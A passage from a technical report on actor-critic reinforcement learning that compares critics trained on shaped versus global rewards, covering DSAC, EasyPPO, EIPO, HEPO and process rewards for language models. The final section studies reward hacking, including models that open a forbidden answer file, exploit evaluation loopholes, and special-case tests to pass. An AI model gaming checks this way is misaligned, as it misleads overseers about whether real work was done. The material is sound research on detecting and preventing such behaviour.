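Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, had blamed a different part of the algorithm, the entropy target. DSAC adjusts the weight of its entropy bonus until the policy's entropy reaches this target, which the original version set at 98% of the maximum. In a game with nine actions, that forces the policy to stay almost random. The target can also be too low. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy's entropy never fell below about 0.1, so with a target of 0.022 (1% of the maximum),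 the algorithm kept shrinking the weight towards zero. Xu and colleagues lowered the target gradually instead, which beat every fixed target they tried in 8 of 24 environments (three runs).

Asad and colleagues kept the fixed target but removed the bonus from the critic, and this version performed substantially better than the gradual method. They also tested a third explanation, that DSAC is too pessimistic because it takes the lower of two critics' predictions. The decoupled version worked well with one critic or two.

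However, coupling is harmful mainly when the weight is adjusted automatically. With a fixed weight tuned separately for each game, DSAC performed well even with the bonus in the critic. This fits the moving-target explanation, because a fixed weight removes one source of drift. The decoupled version's practical advantage is that it works without this tuning, so a designer who is able to tune the weight may gain little from separation.

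The same work contains a theorem that seems to favour the matched critic. For problems small enough to store a value for every state and action, Asad and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks as training goes on, but only down to a floor proportional to

$$|\tau - \zeta| \ln A,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The floor is zero when the two weights match. There is no contradiction with the experiments, because the theorem measures the shortfall on reward plus entropy, and the Atari scores count only the game's reward. The theorem also leaves out the errors of a neural network, which is where a drifting target would do its damage.

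### Over-long answers in language-model training

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes reach their length limit before they finish an answer. The reward then reflects an incomplete attempt, so many designers leave such answers out of the policy's update. With PPO, they must also decide whether the critic should learn from these answers. This is similar to deciding whether to separate the critic from a shaped reward, although no shaping signal is involved, because the critic can predict the reward either for everything the policy does or only for the part it is trained on.

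In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. They compared three ways of handling unfinished answers.

| Unfinished answers left out of | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Both the policy's and the critic's data | Finished answers improved, but nearly all answers became unfinished |
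| The policy's data only | Higher reward and fewer unfinished answers overall, with a setback near step 160 |

The second result has a mathematical explanation. Let $C$ be the event that the model finishes its answer. If neither network is trained on unfinished answers, the critic learns the average reward of finished ones, and the policy update follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$. This objective doesn't reward the model for finishing, so a model that finished only one answer in a hundred would still get a perfect score if all its finished answers were correct.

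If the critic learns from all answers, the average update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \left(V_C - V_{\text{all}}\right) \nabla_\theta \log P(C),$$

where $V_C$ is the average reward of finished answers and $V_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all answers. Suppose half the answers are finished and earn 0.6 on average, and the rest earn nothing. Then $V_C$ is 0.6 and $V_{\text{all}}$ is 0.3. With the restricted critic, finished answers have an average advantage of zero. With the full critic their average advantage is +0.3, so the update makes finishing more likely. As unfinished answers become rarer, the two averages converge and this extra push fades.

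These experiments used $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, so the critic served only as a baseline. A baseline normally does not change the average update, but this holds only if the update uses every sampled answer. If the designer selects answers based on their outcomes, the baseline changes the average update and therefore affects what the model learns.

Policy-only filtering was unreliable, though. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with three different starting points for the critic, two of the three runs collapsed. On mathematical problems, the filtered version at first performed about as well as unfiltered PPO, then collapsed. In a task that required searching for information, its accuracy improved and later fell almost to zero, as did unfiltered PPO's.

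They traced much of the remaining instability to noise in the critic's training. For a critic with a linear output layer, the average squared size of the gradient for a prompt is proportional to

$$\left(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s).$$

The first term shrinks as the critic learns, but the second doesn't. Prompts whose rewards vary widely can therefore dominate the updates even after the critic has learned their average. The full EasyPPO method divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits each batch into four smaller ones, so that when the algorithm limits the size of the gradient, a few extreme answers affect less of the training.

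The table shows the best validation score of each method, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one run per task.

| Method | Programming | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no filtering | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, policy-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO didn't collapse on any task, nor in any of the three repeated programming runs. Three runs are too few to establish a difference in collapse rates. Two collapses placed at random among the six repeated runs would both fall in the policy-only group one time in five. The pattern across tasks is more consistent. Filtering alone left training fragile on all three tasks, and changing how the critic learned made it steadier. How a designer trains the critic may matter as much as which reward it predicts.

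JustRL II (2026), a recipe from the MiniCPM RL Team, comes closer to separating the rewards themselves. According to Zhou and colleagues, it leaves penalties for long answers out of the critic's training. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 81% on a set of competition mathematics problems and was still improving late in training, while the baseline stopped at 74%. But the baseline had no critic, so the gain may come from adding a critic rather than from keeping the length penalty out of its training.

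### When a separate critic diverges

Giving a signal its own critic can also make learning less stable. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, report a failure in SAC-Lagrangian, a safe-learning method with separate critics for reward and cost. Each unsafe step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the true expected cost always lies between 0 and 100. In one run, the cost critic's estimate fell to about −800, and the agent's return collapsed.

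The policy was trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it favoured those whose cost the critic underestimated. Bootstrapping then fed these errors back into the critic's own targets. If the critic predicts −10 for the policy's next action and the current step is safe, the target for the current action is −9.9, although no cost can be negative. Nothing stopped the estimates from falling, and the lower they fell, the more strongly training pushed the policy towards those actions. Simsir and colleagues fixed the problem by preventing the cost estimate from going below zero.

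A matched critic can make similar mistakes, since a policy will exploit errors in any critic that it optimises directly. Splitting the rewards creates another estimate to exploit, and the policy's weight on cost multiplies any error in that estimate. But splitting also lets the designer rule out some errors, because a cost can't be negative, whereas a sum of rewards and penalties may have no such obvious limit.

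Training a critic on the right reward doesn't prevent exploitation either. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes language models that learned from a frozen critic's scores, which estimated whether their answers were correct. Longer answers were wrong more often, but the scores fell with length by more than the drop in accuracy justified. A policy rewarded with the raw scores began answering without reasoning first, because shorter answers scored higher whether or not they were right.

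Simsir and colleagues also compared two ways to apply a safety penalty. Their policy generates several candidate actions, scores them with a reward critic, and learns to produce the better ones more often. In their own method, the critic learns from a reward that includes the penalty, so it is a matched critic. In the alternative, the critic learns from the task reward, and the penalty is applied directly to the weights on the candidate actions.

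The alternative was unstable on two of the three tasks. Its returns dropped sharply in a driving task and only partly recovered, and in a task that rewarded circling, they never recovered. The matched version learned steadily in both. In HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, the alternative earned a higher return while staying close to the cost limit. The matched version's penalty depended on how likely and how soon the next violation was, while the alternative used a conventional Lagrangian penalty, so placement may not explain the whole difference. The result still conflicts with SACLite's and suggests that a matched critic can be more stable when the signal predicts consequences several steps ahead.

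### Mismatches that designers already accept

Actor-critic theory usually assumes that the policy and the critic share a discount factor as well as a reward. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche et al., 2022) points out that in most implementations they don't. If the goal is the discounted return, the policy update at step $t$ should be weighted by $\gamma^t$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces an update 300 steps into an episode to 5% of its size. Practitioners usually leave this weight out but still train a discounted critic. If the goal is the plain sum of rewards, the critic shouldn't discount, but it usually does.

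Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated robots to maximize the undiscounted return, with 30 runs per setting. They tried critic discount factors from 0.95 to 1, and the best was always below 1, even though only a factor of 1 matches the goal. Part of the reason is that discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards. To look for other reasons, they trained the critic on one-step targets, which contain less of this noise, and a factor below 1 was still better.

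Zhang and colleagues then averaged each target over additional transitions sampled from the same state. This should reduce noise further if the critic predicts well in states it hasn't trained on. That roughly held at a discount factor of 0.99, but without discounting, the averaging significantly lowered performance on four of the six tasks. They conclude that useful features are also harder for networks to learn when predictions are undiscounted.

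A critic with the wrong target can therefore train a better policy if that target is easier to learn. A global-reward critic could help in the same way when the shaping signal is noisy or keeps changing. It would not have this advantage when the signal is dense and predictable and the global reward is sparse, because leaving out the signal would remove only the easy part of the prediction. The mismatch can also hurt performance, since the version with matching discount factors did better in tasks where the sign of the reward flipped partway through an episode.

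Language-model training often uses a milder mismatch, in which the policy and the critic have different values of $\lambda$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes the usual form, where the critic learns from complete returns ($\lambda = 1$) and the policy's advantages use a lower setting. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) keeps the critic at 1 and sets the policy's value according to the length $L$ of the answer:

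$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.4\,L}.$$

With this rule, the final reward keeps a weight of about 8% in the advantage of the first token, however long the answer is. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99, its weight after 1,000 tokens would be about 0.004%, so early tokens would depend almost entirely on the critic. The fixed setting fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on new problems declined. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 prevented the decline but slowed learning, and the length-dependent rule gave the best compromise. Both networks are trained on the same reward here, so the bias from relying on the critic shrinks as the critic improves, unlike the bias from a global-reward critic.

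### An ablation that would settle the question

None of these experiments, not even the comparison of SAC with SACLite, varies only the critic's reward while keeping the policy's objective the same. A more decisive experiment would train PPO with the same shaping signal and four kinds of critic:

- a matched critic;
- a matched critic with the signal's moving average subtracted, as in SACZero;
- one critic per reward, with their advantages added;
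- a global-reward critic, with the signal added only to the observed rewards.

All four versions should have the same inputs and total number of parameters. The experimenter should also turn off advantage normalisation, because it would rescale the rewards differently in each version. Three comparisons would then distinguish between the explanations.

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
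| Matched critic and centred critic | Whether drift in the average signal causes the instability |
| Matched critic and one critic per reward | Whether two separate targets are easier to learn than their sum |
| One critic per reward and global-reward critic | What happens when no critic predicts the signal |

Running each version with a constant signal and with a fading one would also test the moving-target explanation, because the differences between versions should shrink when the signal is constant. Comparing tasks with and without terminal states would show how much reward inflation contributes.

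Each version also needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials for each. Critics can need very different settings from policies. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the critic at 30 times the policy's learning rate. A learning rate chosen for the matched critic could make another version look unstable only because the rate doesn't suit it.

Stability should be judged from individual runs, which takes more seeds than most of these studies used. A method that collapses in a third of runs has about a 30% chance of showing no collapse in three runs, but less than a 2% chance in ten.

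The most informative setting would be $\lambda = 1$ with complete episodes, where all four versions follow the same average gradient. In this setting, an accurate matched critic should usually be less noisy than a global-reward critic when the signal is large. If the global-reward critic still collapsed less often, it would probably be because the matched critic had failed to learn its target.

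## Whether separation keeps the policy on the true goal

A critic can correctly predict a falling global return without correcting the policy. In the two-path example, suppose the policy has drifted until it takes path B, which earns only shaping bonuses, 90% of the time. An exact global-reward critic now predicts 0.1 at the start, down from 0.5 when the agent took both paths equally often. With full returns ($\lambda = 1$), path A has an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and path B has 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Because the critic acts only as a baseline here, its lower prediction raises both advantages by the same amount. B still leads by 0.2, as before, so the drift continues.

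The global critic's estimate can keep the policy on the true goal only if it changes the policy update. It can do this by serving as the main source of the policy's gradient, by fading out the shaping signal until only the global reward is left, or through a constraint that keeps the global return from falling below a set level.

### The global estimate as the source of the gradient

Lowering $\lambda$ below about 0.82 switches the policy to path A in the two-path example, but this fails if a single large bonus is given close to the decision. A designer can avoid that risk by dropping the external shaping signal and rewarding each step with the global critic's own estimates, provided the estimates take the right form.

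Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this for rewards that score each step by how well things tend to turn out under some reference policy $\mu$. They prove that if the score is the advantage $A^\mu$, the policy with the highest total score also has the highest global return. The proof rests on the performance difference lemma, which for undiscounted episodes is

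$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J_R(\pi) - J_R(\mu).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the left side maximises $J_R(\pi)$.

Action values lack this property. Suppose an agent first chooses between X and Y and then acts once more. After X, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. After Y, both earn 0.8. A reference policy that acts at random averages 0.5 after X and 0.8 after Y. Adding up action values gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the best route through X and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for either route through Y, so the agent chooses Y even though X can earn more. Adding up advantages gives 0.35 for the best route through X and 0.15 for Y, which is how far each route's reward exceeds the reference policy's average of 0.65.

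The guarantee weakens as the advantage estimates become less accurate, especially in long tasks or when the new policy visits states that were rare in the data used for the estimates. The method also loses the outside information that made shaping attractive, because it computes advantages from the global reward alone. If the reference policy never earns any reward, every advantage is zero.

### EIPO: matching a policy trained on the global reward

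Fading out the shaping advice lets the agent use outside information and still end up training on the global reward alone. However, PIES fades its advice on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the global return is rising or falling. A constraint instead adjusts the shaping according to that return.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed such a constraint for exploration bonuses. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest shaped return among those with the best possible global return:

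$$\max_\pi J_{R+F}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi').$$

Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy, $\pi_R$, on the global reward alone and uses its return as the standard. A Lagrange multiplier $\alpha \ge 0$ then puts a price on falling short:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\, \max_\pi\; J_{R+F}(\pi) + \alpha\left[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\right].$$

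Collecting the terms that depend on $\pi$ shows that the policy learns from the reward $(1+\alpha)\,r + F$. With step size $\eta$, the multiplier follows

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\left[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\right],$$

but never goes below zero. It rises while the policy lags behind its reference and falls when the policy does better.

In the two-path example, the reference policy learns to take A and earns a global reward of 1. A policy that takes B earns no global reward, so $\alpha$ grows by $\eta$ at each update. Path A is worth $1 + \alpha$ to the policy and path B is worth 1.2, so the policy prefers A once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2. When the policy also earns a global reward of 1, the gap between the two policies' global rewards is zero and $\alpha$ stops changing.

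EIPO trains one critic on the global return of $\pi_R$ and another on the shaped return of $\pi$. When it updates $\pi$ with data from $\pi_R$, the credit for each action is

$$r_t + F_t + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma V_R(s_{t+1}) - V_R(s_t)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the global advantage, so here the global-reward critic does influence the policy, and its influence grows as the policy falls further behind.

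Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places every episode and so never stopped being novel. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus stayed among the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus, while EIPO did slightly better than both (five seeds). EIPO's multiplier fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, which favoured exploration, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

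In tests on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game, a run with the ordinary bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run without a bonus, which is no better than chance. An EIPO run had a 65% chance of beating a run without a bonus. In the games where the bonus helps most, EIPO did about as well as the bonus alone, so the constraint did not remove the benefit of exploring.

In a comparison of the constraint with fading, EIPO won 59% of the time against a version whose bonus shrank on a fixed linear schedule. In most games the multiplier rose during training, which reduced the bonus's influence much as a fading schedule would. In Carnival it fell late in training, and the score jumped at the same time. A schedule that only reduces the bonus could not have increased its influence at that point.

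EIPO also had a second policy to learn from, so the 59% does not measure the effect of the constraint alone. A control method that kept its exploring policy close to a policy trained on the global reward, but did not require equal returns, did no better than an ordinary bonus, so the similarity of the two policies is unlikely to explain EIPO's results. EIPO's gains were less consistent when it used a different type of novelty bonus, possibly because the starting value and step size of $\alpha$ no longer suited the bonus.

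### HEPO: beating a policy trained on the heuristic

EIPO's standard is only as demanding as the policy that sets it. If a robot hand never solves its task by chance, a policy trained on the global reward alone scores zero, and any policy satisfies the constraint. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore changed the reference. In heuristic enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), the reference policy $\pi_F$ learns only from the hand-made reward:

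$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) + J_F(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge J_R(\pi_F).$$

HEPO trains both policies at once. Each collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it. Each policy has one critic for the global reward and one for the heuristic, four in total, and the main policy follows the combined advantage

$$(1+\alpha)\,A_R + A_F.$$

This is the arrangement with one critic per reward, with a weight that adjusts itself. The critics also supply the estimate that moves the weight:

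$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[A_R^{\pi_F}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_F}\left[A_R^{\pi}\right]\right).$$

The first average measures how much better the main policy's actions are than the reference policy's usual ones, in global reward. The second swaps the two policies. If the averages are +0.2 and −0.1, the main policy is doing better and, as in EIPO, the multiplier falls, by 0.0015 with $\eta = 0.01$. (One line of the paper's appendix has a minus sign in front of $\alpha$ in the objective, but the next line and the update rule both need a plus.) The estimates vary widely, so Lee and colleagues use the median of the last eight.

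The tests of HEPO covered nine robot tasks from the IsaacGym simulator and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, with five seeds each. These benchmarks come with carefully engineered heuristic rewards, and the baseline was a policy trained on the heuristic alone. HEPO beat the baseline 62% of the time, a statistically significant margin, and no other method beat it. EIPO did better than training on the global reward alone, but not better than the baseline. Training on a plain sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the baseline.

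The heuristic often contains the global reward, which helps explain how a policy could do so well on the heuristic alone. In the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to cover ground, the global reward is the robot's progress. The heuristic combines that progress with bonuses for staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for wasted energy.

Potential-based shaping did no better than training on the global reward alone. This result doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the guarantee of an unchanged optimum rarely holds in practice. They used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, so the agent received the change in the heuristic from one step to the next. A reward for running fast becomes a reward for speeding up, which is a much poorer guide. A poor potential can slow learning without changing the optimum, and these agents evidently did not get near the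 optimum.

To test HEPO with rewards written by non-experts, researchers asked 12 graduate students with varying experience to each design a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. Half worked with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all 12 final versions. On a scale where 1 is PPO's score with the benchmark's own heuristic, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO 0.44, and HEPO did significantly better with nine of the 12 rewards. Two students had given the distance term the wrong sign, so their heuristics rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

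In this comparison, PPO learned only from the students' rewards, whereas HEPO also received the task reward. The results do not include a policy trained on a plain sum of the two, so some of HEPO's lead may come from training on the task reward at all. On three benchmark tasks, the plain sum was sensitive to the heuristic's weight and HEPO was not, which suggests that the constraint adds something. But the comparison using the students' rewards covers a single task, and no experiment separates the effect of the constraint from that of the four critics or the shared data.

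HEPO's floor can also be too low, as in the two-path example. A policy trained only on the bonuses takes path B and earns no global reward. HEPO then requires a global return of at least zero, which path B satisfies, so $\alpha$ stays at zero and the policy takes B. EIPO would have moved it to A. But if the agent could hardly ever find A's reward without help, EIPO's reference policy would be the useless one. A designer has to judge which reference policy is more likely to do well on the global reward. Across the students' 12 rewards, HEPO's scores correlated strongly (0.9) with those of the heuristic alone, as one would expect of a method that uses the heuristic policy as its reference.

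### Process rewards in language models

Developers of language models often reward the individual steps of an answer as well as its result. The outcome reward is then the global reward, and the process reward for the steps is the shaping signal. Most of this work builds on GRPO, which has no learned critic. The results show how policies drift from the goal and how to correct the drift, but not what a separate critic would add.

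Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Its tasks ranged from choosing shots to a "fine cut" with sound and transitions. A second model judged every turn, giving +1 for useful new information or real progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for errors. The advantage of turn $t$ in attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + w\, A_{i,t}^{\text{process}},$$

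with each part normalised separately. One version kept $w$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30. The table gives scores on films the model had not seen, where 1 is the maximum.

| Training | Choosing shots | Fine cut | All tasks | Attempts that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
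| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Fading process weight | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model had learned to keep gathering evidence. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone, and often reached a limit on turns or length before delivering an edit. It scored about the same at choosing shots as an agent that selected all of them.

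The outcome reward was part of the update throughout this decline, so the global signal has to outweigh the shaping signal as well as enter the update. Suppose an attempt does worse than average, with an outcome advantage of −0.5, but one of its inspections has a process advantage of +1.5. If the process advantage is weighted by 0.5, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25, and the update makes that inspection more likely.

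Fading the weight repaired most of the damage and kept the early benefit, especially on the fine cut, where the untrained model's attempts mixed many bad turns with good ones. An outcome reward for the whole attempt cannot separate the two. But each method had only one training run, and the fading run started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to fade after seeing where the fixed run went wrong. A designer with a new task would first have to find when to fade, which is the problem a constraint is meant to solve.

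Drift can take several forms, and Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found three while training models on mathematics with a reward model that scored each step:

- The model wrote steps of general reflection, which scored well, and never solved the problem.
- It put its whole answer into one enormous step, because the baseline they used at first penalised answers with more steps.
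- It wrote something irrelevant, such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The reward model read each step without knowing that nothing would follow, and scored these steps highly.

They traced the first form to the usual practice of summing future rewards. Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.3, where the first two are reflection and the third contains the error. The sums from each step onwards are 1.3, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, so training encourages the reflection and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Their method, PURE, assigns the lowest score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and zero to later steps, so the values become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Adding more high-scoring steps can therefore no longer offset an error.

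With summed rewards, training collapsed by step 25. With PURE, it was stable for more than 200 steps, but around step 270 the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. Changing how the algorithm assigned credit had delayed the drift but not prevented it. Adding a small amount of the global reward did prevent it. When 800 of the 8,000 training problems also had a reward for a correct final answer, training remained stable, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the process reward alone and 48.3% for the correct-answer reward alone. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the 49.3% does not reflect the later collapse.

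Cheng and colleagues did not use a critic in their main experiments. They also tried a version with a learned value network, which took about 30% more computing time and was slightly steadier towards the end. They did not compare networks that predicted different rewards.

*PRPO*, by Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), keeps all the step scores and shifts them by the result. It divides an answer into segments where the model's uncertainty peaks, scores each segment from 0 to 1, and gives the tokens in a segment with score $p$ the advantage

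$$\frac{p - 0.5}{0.289} + \left(R - \bar R\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average outcome reward of the answers to that prompt. With the process part alone, a model's answers became shorter and shorter until they were meaningless. With both parts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 64.4% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. PURE reached 64.2% in the same test, a difference of one problem, and simply adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%.

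The shift is too small to make the outcome decisive, although Ding and colleagues describe it as aligning the two signals. For rewards of 0 or 1, the outcome part is always above −1, so any segment that scores more than about 0.79 has a positive advantage, even in a wrong answer. The method depends heavily on where the segments begin. When the researchers placed the boundaries at random, accuracy dropped to 2.4%, even though the update still included the outcome reward. The untrained model scored 49.8% with a few worked examples.

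*VeriGate*, by Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), gives the outcome stricter priority. If a prompt's sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, only the outcome reward counts. The process reward applies only when every answer is wrong, because the outcome reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In effect, this fades the process reward prompt by prompt, according to the measured outcome. Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy improvements of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

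The switch gives less protection on harder problems. Before training, the smaller model got every sampled answer wrong on 46% of the prompts in one standard set and on 83% in a harder one, so the process reward would drive most of the updates on the harder set. VeriGate also adds up future step scores, as did the version that collapsed for Cheng and colleagues. It subtracts the prompt's average and divides by the standard deviation, so raising every total by the same amount has no effect. But if step scores are positive, a wrong answer with ten good-looking steps still gets more credit at its start than one with five.

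### Measuring goal fidelity directly

An experiment on the critic itself would need a shaping signal that helps at first and misleads later, as the process reward did in video editing. It could use PPO with the same kinds of critic as the stability test. The experimenter should report both the final policy's goal fidelity and how far the global return has fallen from its peak, since choosing the best checkpoint would hide the drift.

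One version should train a global-reward critic that has no influence on the policy. Comparing its predictions with measured returns would show whether they reveal the drift, and how soon. The other versions would use the same critic to influence the policy, through a lower $\lambda$, a rule that fades the signal when the predicted return falls, or a constraint. Constraint methods train a second policy, so every version should have the same total amount of data. As in the stability test, $\lambda = 1$ with complete episodes and no normalisation would be a useful check, because any difference in goal fidelity there must come from noise or a poorly trained critic.

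Repeating this with stronger and weaker shaping signals would show how large the signal can be before the policy stops pursuing the goal. In the two-path example, the limit on the bonus weight is about 0.83 with a matched critic. A global-reward critic raises it only to 0.88 at the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, but to 1.43 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

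## What happens when the global reward is itself imperfect

The global reward, which this report has so far treated as what people want, is often a substitute that a computer can calculate. Developers who want helpful answers can't ask a person to judge every answer during training, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers who want working software run automatic tests. Either substitute can give a high score to something nobody wanted, such as a program that detects when it is being tested and prints the expected results.

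*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such failures into two overlapping groups: flawed scoring rules, and reasonable rules in an environment with a bug or loophole. The designer has to change what the agent earns reward for in the first case and close the bug or loophole in the second, and neither fix involves the critic.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Let $R$ be the global reward as the computer calculates it, and let $R_{\text{int}}$ be the intended reward, which would match people's wishes exactly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

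$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{int}}(\pi) > J_{\text{int}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the calculated return and lowers the intended one. The definition applies to any pair of rewards. In the two-path example, the shaped reward ranks path B above path A and the global reward ranks A above B, so that pair of rewards is also hackable. A global-reward critic addresses only the mismatch between the shaped and global rewards, not a mismatch between $R$ and $R_{\text{int}}$.

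Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always clean or always skip each room, this omission is safe, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. The omission becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 to the owner. If it instead always cleans the attic and nothing else, its reward rises to 1 but its worth to the owner falls to 1.

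Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If neither sum is constant and the two don't always rise and fall together, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Potential-based shaping meets the condition because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, but a reward model with even slight errors generally does not.

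The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest studying when a hackable reward is safe to optimise for a limited time.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long training on an imperfect reward keeps improving performance on the true one. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then used PPO to train a language model on a proxy's scores.

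The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the gold score roughly followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first term is the gain in gold score from training on the proxy, and the second is the reduction caused by the proxy's errors. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to its starting level at $d \approx 7.4$. Larger proxy models and more labels gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

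Most of these runs had no KL penalty or other shaping signal, so PPO's critic predicted only the proxy reward. A matched critic and a global-reward critic would have been the same network, and the gold score still fell. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, it acted like early stopping. The model stayed closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

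That experiment used models from the GPT-3 series, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appeared in 2024 in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Models can also exploit automatic checkers. Booth (2026), in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire gave small models mathematical puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct solutions, taught the models to look in the file almost every time. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often found the loopholes deliberately built into four games.

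Current models differ widely in how often they exploit gaps in the scoring. In tests by the startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

### A critic learns the errors of its reward

Write the global reward as $R = R_{\text{int}} + E$, where $E$ is the error. Expected returns add, so a perfect global-reward critic predicts

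$$V_R(s) = V_{\text{int}}(s) + V_E(s).$$

More training makes the critic better at predicting the error along with everything else.

Suppose a model writes programs that must pass a set of tests. The designer wants only honest passes, and an honest attempt passes 60% of the time. An exploit that special-cases the tests always passes but is worth nothing to the designer. While the model makes only honest attempts, the critic predicts 0.6. The first exploit receives a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.4, so exploits become more likely. Once half the attempts are exploits, the critic correctly predicts 0.8. Exploits then have an advantage of +0.2, and honest attempts average −0.2. The predicted return has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, while the intended return has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3.

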